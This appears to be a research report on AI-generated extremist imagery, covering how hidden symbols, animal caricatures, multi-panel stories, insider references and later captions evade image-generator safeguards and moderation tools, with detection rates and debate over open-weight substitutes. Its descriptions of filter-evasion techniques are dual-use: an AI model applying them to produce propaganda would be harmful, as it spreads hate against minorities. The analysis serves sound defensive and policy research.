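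They also want AI companies and social media platforms to exchange warnings routinely, with contributions from outside researchers and people who work to prevent violence. GIFCT set up a group for this among its members in early 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, already shares safety information, though it doesn't specialise in extremism. Such a channel might have alerted Grok's developer to the weakness that Mindgard reported to OpenAI in May, before Axios wrote about it in July. The recommendations are voluntary, however, and the channel would work only if the developer joined and acted on the warning. Warnings would also need enough detail for another company to find the weakness in its own tool, so the channel would need strict limits on who could read them.

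## Which kinds of extremist image are hardest for a safeguard to catch?

The hardest extremist images to catch are ordinary scenes that become propaganda only because of who posts them and with what caption. A swastika is much easier to detect, although a safeguard must still distinguish images that promote Nazism from those that don't. Symbols hidden in harmless scenes, ordinary things that are hateful in combination, and references that only insiders recognise fall between the two in difficulty.

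### Visible symbols

An output filter is best placed to catch a visible symbol, but many moderation tools do this badly. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on 39 images that openly displayed hate symbols. The best of the four commercial tools caught 17. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, flagged all 39 when asked whether the images were hateful or inappropriate.

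That perfect score means less than it seems to, because a system that flagged every picture would also have scored 100 per cent. The 39 images did not include a museum display, a scene from a war film or a Hindu temple decorated with swastikas. A filter that blocked every swastika would block all of these, along with the teacher's 1930s street. Distinguishing these images from a recruitment poster takes context that usually only the chat model has.

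### Symbols hidden in a scene

Some image generators let users blend a second shape into a picture, so that a landscape also forms a word or an emblem from a distance. Artists popularised the effect, and extremists took it up in 2023. ADL's *Propaganda for Fun* documents a winter cabin that concealed an SS death's head, a crowd of migrants that formed an antisemitic caricature, and a family scene that spelled out a call to destroy Israel with nuclear weapons. On 20 April 2024, Hitler's birthday, a white supremacist group rented three billboards near Detroit, one of which showed a mountain range with Hitler's face apparently hidden in it. The billboard company apologised and said the messages had been "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters".

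Qu and colleagues built a set of 1,571 such images with an open-weight model whose safety checker they had switched off. The study therefore measures detection, not whether ChatGPT or Gemini would make the images. These are the results for symbols, and those for hidden slurs were similar:

| Tool | Openly shown symbols caught | Hidden symbols caught |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 2.6% | 1.0% |
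| Google SafeSearch | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft, image moderation | 12.8% | 0.9% |
| Microsoft, multimodal moderation | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| Q16, an open-source classifier | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3.2% |

There seems to be no published test of whether the output filters in today's consumer image generators do better. The models that such filters could use have improved. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) showed two recent models pictures of a fogged mirror in which the outline of a harmless object was visible only as a clear patch. With ten answers to choose from, GPT-6 Luna identified 51.6 per cent of the objects and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.3 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for people. However, the task required the models to identify an object, whereas a filter checking millions of ordinary pictures may never look for one.

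Extra processing can reveal a hidden shape. In Qu and colleagues' study, blurring the pictures and then raising their contrast increased GPT-4o's detection rate from 3 to 70 per cent. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to reconstruct the hidden outline before a model tried to name it. This raised the share of harmless outlines that the model recognised from 6.3 to 60.2 per cent and added only about 7 milliseconds per picture. The method worked much less well on images from some other generation tools, with accuracy below 5 per cent on one of them.

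A detector that catches more hidden shapes also flags more harmless ones, such as puzzles, advertisements and the art that started the trend. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) included harmless hidden digits in its test. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Simple processing scored at most about 60 per cent, little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The paper's detector, which compares several processed versions of a picture with a library of known slurs and symbols, scored 93.2 per cent. It passed 90.6 per cent of the harmless digits, which implies that it caught about 96 per cent of the hidden hate. All the harmless pictures had something hidden in them, so the test doesn't show how often the detector would flag an ordinary photograph.

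### Ordinary things in a hateful combination

In July 2024, less than three hours after a knife attack that killed three children in Southport, England, an account on X posted an AI-generated picture. In the picture, a child wearing a T-shirt with the British flag on it cries near the Houses of Parliament, while men with beards and traditional Muslim clothes stand behind, one of them brandishing a knife. The post had 900,000 views within days (Quinn and Milmo, 2024, *Far right How bots and AI are fuelling resurgence*). The clothes, the knife and the child are not hateful in themselves, but together they present Muslims as a threat to British children. *The Weaponisation of AI* (Buarque, 2025) connects the visual storytelling around the riots that followed with the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with migrants.

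A chat model or an output filter could catch such a picture if it judged the whole scene instead of each object separately. But it might then also block a newspaper illustration of a real attack or a poster for a thriller.

A hateful scene is harder to catch when animals replace the people in it. Nazi propaganda drew Jews as rats and octopuses, and *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested how current tools handle the same technique. The researchers took 65 racist or antisemitic scenes from 4chan and Wikimedia Commons and asked the tools for versions with animals or a toy character instead of people. Through the developer interface, GPT-Image-2 made a hateful picture for 66.6 per cent of written requests, and Gemini 3.1 Flash for 97.2 per cent. The human judges had first seen the scenes with people in them, so an ordinary viewer might recognise fewer of the pictures as hateful.

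Detection was also weak. Of 4,370 hateful pictures from the experiment, GPT-5.5 caught 73.9 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 42.5 per cent. All five detectors in the main test missed the same 10.4 per cent. Chu and colleagues left two commercial moderation tools out of the main test because they did so badly, missing all 30 of the Wikimedia images, which showed human beings.

Training a detector on this kind of picture helped a great deal. Chu and colleagues' detector reached an F1 score of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. If its errors were split evenly, it missed about 73 of 3,495 hateful pictures and wrongly flagged about 73 of 3,650 harmless ones. It might still struggle with works like Art Spiegelman's *Maus*, a graphic novel about the Holocaust that depicts Jews as mice to turn Nazi imagery against the Nazis.

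A hateful message can also depend on the combination of several pictures. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two illustrations from a 1936 Nazi children's book. In the first, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the second, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Neither scene conveys much alone, but together they imply that the lawyer robbed his clients.

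Leng and colleagues adapted 55 stories, most of them racist or antisemitic, into series of two to five ordinary-looking pictures. They asked five Gemini and GPT-Image models to generate the pictures, again through developer interfaces. Completed series conveyed the intended story more than 80 per cent of the time, and those from GPT-Image-2 did so 99.0 per cent of the time. Newer models did this more reliably than their predecessors because they kept characters more consistent from one picture to the next.

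Filters built to check single images caught at most 34.9 per cent of these stories. A monitor that read all of a conversation's requests together caught 97.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.82 per cent of harmless stories. Those rates are consistent with 9 misses and 6 false alarms in 330 stories of each kind. The false-alarm rate is impressive because the researchers made the harmless stories by changing the hateful ones as little as possible. But a teacher who wanted a comic explaining how the 1936 book worked would be asking for the hateful version, and to allow it the monitor would need to recognise why the teacher wanted it as well as what happens in the story.

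### References that only insiders know

A reference to a little-known group or attacker can pass every layer of a safeguard because the layers lack the information needed to recognise it, although the audience often has that information. GNET described Telegram channels devoted to accelerationist AI memes that had several thousand subscribers, and followers there can identify a movement by its typeface.

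Some extremist references are hard to catch because they also appear in everyday images. Risius and David's *Hollow‑Earth myths and Nazi UFOs on TikTok* reports an analysis of more than 43,000 TikTok videos about a mythical white utopia inside the Earth, many of them AI-made. A number that hints at Holocaust denial appears in hundreds of the videos. An output filter could easily read the number, but a rule against it would also block pictures of house numbers, price tags and football shirts. A better rule would require a second sign, such as a Nazi uniform or a conversation about the Holocaust, but it would miss pictures where the number is the only sign.

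Knowledge of such references also goes out of date, because a model's training data ends at a certain point and a list of symbols is only as current as its last revision. Extremists have a reason to drop a reference once moderators know it. If a movement replaced 5 per cent of its references every month (an invented figure), a filter last updated a year ago would recognise about 54 per cent of those in use, and one last updated 18 months ago about 40 per cent. Real turnover is less regular, since the swastika has lasted a century and a meme may last a few weeks.

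Chu and colleagues found that some image models didn't recognise the toy character in the test, a fairly recent collectible, and a few drew Labrador dogs instead. A filter based on a model of the same age would presumably also fail to recognise a symbol that a small group adopted last month.

Old entries cause the opposite error, blocking harmless images. The comic and fast-food characters that became far-right memes had ordinary fans first, and if a company blocks the characters, those fans can't generate them either. The block may stay in place long after extremists have moved on. Chen and Soydaner designed their detector so that operators can add a symbol to its library without retraining it, which makes updates quicker. But someone has to notice the symbol first, and by then it is already in use.

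### Captions added later

Sibley and Bowes report that in December 2024 the British far-right figure Steve Laws asked Grok for two pictures of England without immigration. He posted them with the comment that England "looked the same" because immigrants had contributed nothing significant. The comment turned two views of England into an attack on immigrants. The chat model might have detected the purpose from the request, but an output filter would have found nothing to block in the pictures.

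Campaigners in France posted AI images of people approaching a beach in boats, with an anti-immigration slogan written across the images, according to the Irish Examiner's *How the far right is weaponising AI-generated content in Europe*. A prompt filter or an output filter can detect the slogan if the user asks the image generator to add it, but not if the user adds it later in another program. To block the propaganda in that case, the company would have to refuse to generate the boat scene itself, which would also block pictures that a refugee charity, a newspaper or a geography teacher might want.

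Only the social network can check the picture and its caption together, but by then the picture exists and people may already be sharing it.

### Idealised scenes

The clearest cases of borderline content have no symbol, victim or slogan. *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025), by the extremism research organisation ISD, examined 883 posts with AI-made content. Some attacked refugees, immigrants and climate activists, while others idealised Germany as a strong country in need of rescue. ISD found that such material helps give members of far-right groups a shared identity. An image of a mountain village at harvest time can do this for people who already believe that outsiders are about to destroy such places.

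Risius and David found something similar in the hollow-Earth videos, which make an all-white state look appealing by showing elf-like people in a gleaming underground city. They call such content "awful but lawful". Most viewers will take it for fantasy art, so it reaches people who would reject a swastika.

A filter that checks one request or picture at a time could not block these innocent-looking scenes without also blocking family portraits, tourist posters and fantasy book covers. Account monitoring has a slightly better chance of catching them, because hundreds of similar pictures, some with a party's logo, are stronger evidence than one. But it might also flag legitimate users, such as a clothing company that only makes pictures of smiling blond families.

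### What softening removes and what it leaves

Softening an extremist image can make it hard to catch. Crichton and Torres (2026), in *Re-generating hate*, collected far-right images from Telegram and X, drawing on the Dublin riots of 2023 and the Southport unrest of 2024. They converted the images into text, then used commercial image models to generate new pictures from the text. The models often removed the most explicit markers but preserved the underlying bias or expressed it in another form. The abstract doesn't name the models or give a sample size, so "often" can't be turned into a rate.

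Crichton and Torres argue that far-right imagery and commercial image models suit each other because of biases and visual tendencies built into the models. They may be right, but the text came from propaganda and probably carried some of its message. Comparing it with neutral descriptions of the same places and people would help show how much the models added.

Pilipets and Geboers (2025), in *Synthetic imaginaries of "sensitive" AI*, found the opposite in some cases. They gave GPT-4o 50 pictures, ten each from war, protest, art, memes and pornography, and asked it to write and illustrate a story about each one. It wrote all 50 stories at the first attempt, but 38 needed rewriting to comply with OpenAI's policies before it would illustrate them. At least some of the work dates from July 2024, so it probably used an older image model than today's.

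The new pictures usually changed the mood from conflict to harmony or spectacle and pushed the original subject into the background. GPT-4o tagged the original protest pictures with neo-Nazis and extremist messages, but the new ones with multiculturalism and rainbow flags. In the war set, its label for a swastika changed to "right-flag". Because GPT-4o wrote these labels, the description of the swastika may have changed more than the drawing did.

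The two studies started with different pictures, which may explain the difference. Pilipets and Geboers used protest pictures from a Black Lives Matter hashtag on Instagram. Much of the meaning of these pictures was in placards and confrontations, which softening removes. Some placards became posters with hearts and peace slogans. In the far-right pictures, more of the meaning may have been in who appears and how they look, which softening does not change. If this pattern holds in larger tests, softening removes more of the meaning from protest pictures than from far-right propaganda.

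### The dispute over stricter blocking

People who want stricter blocking point to how fast and how widely these images spread. ADL argues that AI propaganda differs from older kinds in its speed, its scale and the little skill it takes to make. Chu and colleagues cite a racist AI-made image on TikTok that had 3.9 million views before its removal. Removing an image does little once that many people have seen it, so it is best to prevent it from being generated.

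Far-right accounts have shared AI-made videos of a future London. TRT World reports that one of them gained over half a million views when the activist Tommy Robinson reposted it. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said that moderation was "consistently failing across all platforms" to stop people from making and sharing such content.

Supporters of stricter rules also distrust the defence that a picture is only a joke. Sengul, Richards and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmful Visual Humour on Far-Right Social Media* that humour makes exclusionary messages seem acceptable. Risius and David found that irony let video makers dismiss critics as people who had missed the joke. A company that allows anything plausibly funny would allow much of the propaganda that Dean and others collected.

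One argument against blocking extremist imagery is that some people have to show extremism in order to explain it. A historian needs the emblem on a uniform to be correct, and a teacher may want pupils to analyse a propaganda poster. For a journalist, the danger is an inaccurate picture that looks accurate. In Pilipets and Geboers' study, war pictures came back looking like scenes from a science-fiction film, with shadowy figures in place of identifiable victims and perpetrators. A statue of Christ by the German sculptor Ernst Barlach, which had nothing to do with extremism, came back as a Buddha in an ancient temple.

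Artists who criticise propaganda sometimes need the same imagery as the propagandists. *How can Art challenge AI's Right-Wing Turn?*, published by the German art gallery Schirn, describes a 2022 work by the artist Lambers, who printed pictures of women in domestic settings on linen and embroidered them with Umberto Eco's descriptions of fascism. The work exposes the link between cosy domestic scenes and far-right ideology. An image generator that refused such scenes because the far right likes them would also refuse Lambers, because she adds her criticism afterwards, as a propagandist would add a slogan.

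Whether an image counts as extremist also depends on who is judging it. Chu and colleagues' annotators, who had training and could study the original scenes, agreed 96 per cent of the time, but White Circle's annotators, who had little guidance, agreed far less about hate. A company under pressure to be strict may treat any heated political subject as a risk. The Black Lives Matter pictures suggest that this can harm people who oppose racism.

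In much of this dispute, the two sides have different pictures in mind. With hidden symbols, animal caricatures and hateful picture stories, the meaning is in material the company can examine, and specialised detectors have caught most cases in tests with few false alarms. ADL's demand for better detection is reasonable for these, provided that the company tests on work like Spiegelman's as well as on ordinary cartoons. For captions and idealised scenes, stricter blocking would refuse a large class of harmless pictures because of what a few people might do with them. Legitimate requests vastly outnumber extremist ones, so nearly everyone refused would be innocent. ADL's other proposal, that companies work with specialists on extremism, would help most with insider references, because the main obstacle there is that the people who run the filters don't recognise them.

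## Do safeguards matter if extremists can turn to other tools?

Stricter blocking may not leave propagandists with fewer pictures, because a blocked user can open a photo editor, try another company's image generator or run an open-weight model at home. If every blocked user did so, refusals would protect nobody and would still inconvenience historians and teachers.

### The substitution argument

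Propagandists made effective pictures long before image generators existed. An illustrator made those in the 1936 Nazi children's book, and the most productive Islamic State supporter in Criezis's collection still drew and edited parts of their pictures by hand.

Open-weight models are a more serious challenge to safeguards than photo-editing software, because they also generate the image. Once someone has downloaded one, no company can filter their requests or close their account. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, counted 100,333 text-to-image models on a single sharing site in May 2026. A propagandist needs only one of these, so it matters little that many are presumably adapted copies of a few originals.

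Withdrawing a model doesn't reliably make it unavailable. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined models for making sexual images. 4chan users shared these models, nearly all through one archive. The original hosts had deleted 63 per cent of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them.

When ChatGPT refuses a request, the easiest alternative is to type it into another consumer tool, which requires no download. Jugendschutz.net's *Grok* describes one such tool that readily made swastikas.

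Defenders of safeguards reply that most people use the tool in front of them, and that extra effort, unfamiliar skills and the risk of a ban make some give up. Suppose safeguards stop a share *b* of the pictures that propagandists want from their usual tool, and the users then make a share *s* of the blocked pictures elsewhere. Total output falls by

*b*(1 − *s*)

If safeguards block 80 per cent of pictures and extremists make 90 per cent of the blocked ones with other tools, output falls by only 8 per cent. If they make only half of the blocked pictures elsewhere, it falls by 40 per cent. The substitution argument holds only if extremists replace nearly all the blocked pictures. Nobody seems to have measured how many they replace, so the evidence is indirect.

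### Quality and ease of use

If open-weight models made much worse pictures, fewer people would switch to them. Two public leaderboards compare models by having people choose the better of two pictures made from the same request, without knowing which model made which. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that trails by *D* points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)) of the comparisons.

In June 2026 the best open-weight model scored 1,230 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* and the leading commercial model scored 1,339, so people would be expected to prefer the open model's picture about 35 per cent of the time. On 29 November the best open model in Arena's art category had 86 per cent of the top score of 1,422 (Arena, 2026). That gap of about 200 points implies that people would prefer the open model's picture about 24 per cent of the time. The leaderboards use different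 requests and voters, so these figures don't show that the gap has grown.

Open image generators trail the best commercial ones, but probably not by enough to deter a propagandist. DALL·E 3, the model behind the 2023 4chan campaign whose pictures spread widely on social networks, now ranks 82nd of the 88 models on Arena, where users vote for the pictures they prefer. The best open model ranks far higher, so anyone can download a model whose pictures voters prefer to DALL·E 3's.

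Ease of use is harder to compare, and there seems to be no published test of how long beginners take with each kind of tool. Cui and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a 4chan board where most people who wanted a sexual picture of someone could not make it themselves. They posted requests and waited for one of a small group of users who had the models, hardware and knowledge. Skill was evidently a barrier, but one skilled person could serve many others, and the most prolific made 780 items. Some users also shared guides that assumed no training in machine learning.

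A user who switches to an open-weight model will meet fewer refusals. In the animal-caricature test by Chu and colleagues, two open-weight models made a hateful picture for 98 and 99 per cent of written requests, compared with 67 per cent for GPT-Image-2. For edits to an existing picture, the rates were 88 per cent for one open-weight model and 68 per cent for GPT-Image-2. The commercial safeguards did prevent some pictures, but users have little reason to switch when about two thirds of their requests succeed.

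### What happened with sexual images

Sexual pictures of real people, made without their consent, provide a better test of whether users switch tools, because most consumer tools block sexual content far more often than extremist content. Cui and colleagues found 24,105 such pictures and videos on the 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. Most of those that an automatic detector could trace were attributed to open-weight models. The researchers saw only a few cases of people getting around a mainstream tool's safeguards. This pattern fits the argument that determined users switch to other tools when consumer tools block their requests.

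The volume of these pictures suggests that safeguards do matter. The board's total is about 590 items a day. In January 2026, when Grok was accepting such requests on X, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, or some 270 times the board's output. The true ratio is smaller, because Oh included pictures that were only suggestive and the board is one of many places to find such material. But The New York Times (2026) found that a few days of Grok's output exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. Open-weight models had been available for years, yet far more people made these pictures once a tool inside a social network would make them on request.

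The restrictions that followed reduced the share of Grok's pictures on X that showed people in minimal clothing. From 9 January, X allowed only paying subscribers to make pictures, and by 13 and 14 January the share had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent, AI Forensics found. Verified users had made only 22 per cent of the pictures before the change, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026). If they kept making pictures at the same pace and nobody else subscribed, the number showing people in minimal clothing would have fallen by about 96 per cent.

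That estimate covers only X. Grok's own app and website still made more explicit pictures, and AI Forensics did not count how many people moved to them. The fall on X therefore shows that *b* was large but gives no information about *s*.

Such restrictions may reduce extremist propaganda less, because committed people make so much of it. One supporter produced three-quarters of the Islamic State pictures that Criezis collected, and a person like that will probably find another tool. Safeguards should have more effect on casual participants, such as those who joined the Bing threads because the tool was free and others were using it. Changes to a default tool may affect racist abuse too. Signify, a company that tracks online hate in sport, saw more reports of abuse after a Grok update in December 2024 made it easier to produce realistic fakes of footballers, according to the Irish Examiner's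 *'It is going to get much worse'*. It gave no count of the pictures, and publicity may have prompted some of the reports.

Safeguards that push the most committed users off consumer tools could also make those users harder to investigate. A company can see what its users request and can pass evidence to the police, but it cannot see what people make with a model on their own computers.

### Does more propaganda mean more terrorism?

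Reducing the volume of propaganda is useful only to the extent that the extra images do harm. Sceptical terrorism researchers accept that generative AI makes propaganda faster and cheaper to produce, but they see limited evidence that it has changed the nature of terrorism. They argue that a new technology matters to terrorists only if it does something useful, is within their reach and has the effect they want. Image generators easily meet the first two conditions, but it is doubtful whether they meet the third.

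People rarely join a violent movement because of a picture. Their existing beliefs and their friends shape how they interpret what they see, and most ignore or reject it. Image generators also help everyone else who wants attention, including the movement's opponents, so each picture may reach fewer people. Some followers may think less of a movement that relies on AI-generated material, particularly in religious movements that prize traditional authority. The sceptics also point to earlier warnings about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction or devastating cyberattacks, made when actual attackers were using knives and vehicles.

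CSIS reaches a similar conclusion and expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It notes that most propaganda fails and that extremist groups often put people off with their brutality and infighting. But it considers AI propaganda especially dangerous just after an attack, when facts are scarce and a false picture can spread before anyone checks it. Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, think AI makes the more likely scenarios, such as producing propaganda, only moderately worse, though small gains in efficiency can compound into large effects.

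Propaganda can help start a riot or frighten a minority out of public life without changing the nature of terrorism. Terrorists have also been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to television to social media, even when their weapons stayed simple, and an image generator is much more like those media than like a weapon.

The sceptics' case would be weaker if court records or interviews showed that AI-made pictures contributed more to recruits' turn to violence than older propaganda did. It would also be weaker if recruitment grew faster in movements that adopted image generators than in similar ones that did not, or if a handful of people with no designers kept an audience that once required a media department. Published cases so far mostly document what extremists made rather than how it affected the people who saw it.

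### The Southport pictures

As evidence of real-world effects, people most often cite the riots in Britain after the Southport attack of July 2024. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes several AI-made items from those days. The best known, a picture of knife-wielding men and a crying child, had about 900,000 views and introduced the slogan "Protect our children". An anti-immigration Facebook group advertised a rally with an AI-made picture of a large crowd at the Middlesbrough cenotaph. A new TikTok account posted AI-made protest posters that got 57,000 views, which Tech Against Terrorism linked to coordinated bots, so some of those views may not have come from people.

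Posts made without an image generator drew similar or larger audiences. The X account that shared the knife picture also posted a false name for the attacker, and that post had more than 1.4 million views by 31 July, according to ISD's *Written Evidence to the Science Innovation and Technology Committee Inquiry* (2025). *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure* (Manzi and Rose, 2025) reports that a post by the actor turned activist Laurence Fox, calling for the permanent removal of Islam from Britain, had over 850,000 views within two days. A figure of 900,000 views was therefore not unusual for a large account that week.

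The best evidence that AI pictures add reach comes from *The X factor* (Buarque, 2026), which studied an X account over the month around the attack. Of the account's 388 posts, 39 had AI-made pictures of racist conspiracy theories. These averaged 1.14 million views, nearly three times the average for other content. But one of them had 11 million views, about a quarter of the total for all 39. Without it, the average drops to about 880,000, a little over twice the average for other content.

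Subject matter could explain part of the remaining gap. All 39 AI-illustrated posts promoted conspiracy theories, and across the two accounts in the study, posts that showed such theories received roughly 30 per cent more amplification than others. It would be fairer to compare the 39 with the account's other 113 or so posts that illustrated the same theories without AI. A comparison within one account cannot establish that AI visuals can make content more viral, though Buarque wrote in 2025 that the result "proves" this.

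None of these figures measures belief or violence. A view means that a post appeared on someone's screen, and the viewer may have agreed with it, laughed at it or scrolled past. A UK parliamentary committee received evidence that AI-made content "bolstered" misinformation during the unrest. The BBC's Marianna Spring told the committee that deepfakes were effective only because algorithms recommended them to a wide audience. Manzi and Rose say only that the platforms' failure to curb false narratives may have contributed significantly to the violence. To find out whether a picture led anyone to riot, researchers would need to know what rioters had seen and what they would have done if they hadn't seen it.

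It is also unclear whether any safeguard failed. CREST does not name the tools behind the pictures, and Buarque writes that the tools used by the account in that study "remain unknown". Under today's rules, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could treat the knife picture as hateful, but it contains no banned symbol and names no terrorist group. At the time, Meta left up two similar pictures, both probably AI-made, because it judged that neither broke its rules. One showed Muslim men chasing a blonde toddler, and the other showed a giant in a union flag T-shirt chasing Muslim men. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews such decisions, later overruled it. The picture of a crowd at a war memorial would pass almost any filter, since inviting people to a protest is legal.

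### Measuring the added harm

To measure what image generators add, researchers would have to compare the harm from propaganda today with the harm there would have been without them. In simplified form,

added harm = *N*₁*V*₁*E*₁ − *N*₀*V*₀*E*₀

where *N* is the number of propaganda pictures, *V* the average views of each and *E* the average effect of a view. The subscript 1 stands for the world with image generators and 0 for the same world without them. If AI doubles the number of pictures but crowded feeds halve the views of each, total exposure stays the same.

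To tell whether AI tools have increased the volume of propaganda, researchers would need to count all propaganda pictures in the same channels before and after the tools became common, not only the AI-made ones. Some AI-made pictures may replace older ones rather than add to the total. The most common type in Dean's Telegram study, for example, was an AI version of an older racist cartoon, which may be posted in place of the original.

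Reach is easier to study, because social networks record views. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) sorts more than 150,000 pairs of X posts and user-written corrections into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated media, and includes engagement figures. The same design could compare AI-made and conventional propaganda, ideally from the same accounts and on the same subjects. However, it would need a different source of posts, because users correct misleading claims, and some propaganda, such as an image of an idealised mountain village, contains no claim to correct.

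Misinformation can spread widely without being very persuasive. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analysed 82,076 misleading posts on X and found that the AI-made ones were more likely to go viral, although they tended to come from smaller accounts. But people perceived them as less believable and less harmful than other misinformation.

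Measuring persuasion requires an experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several in which AI-generated content influenced people at least as well as non-expert humans did. In one, people changed their answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system and by 9 points after talking to another person. These studies used written text and conversations, so they are weak evidence about whether a poster persuades someone who only glances at it.

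A direct test would randomly assign people to see the same message with an AI-made picture, a conventional picture or no picture, and measure their attitudes immediately and some weeks later. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 10 to 12 per cent. They would also have to justify showing extremist propaganda to thousands of volunteers. They could measure only attitudes, because violence is far too rare to appear in an experiment of that size.
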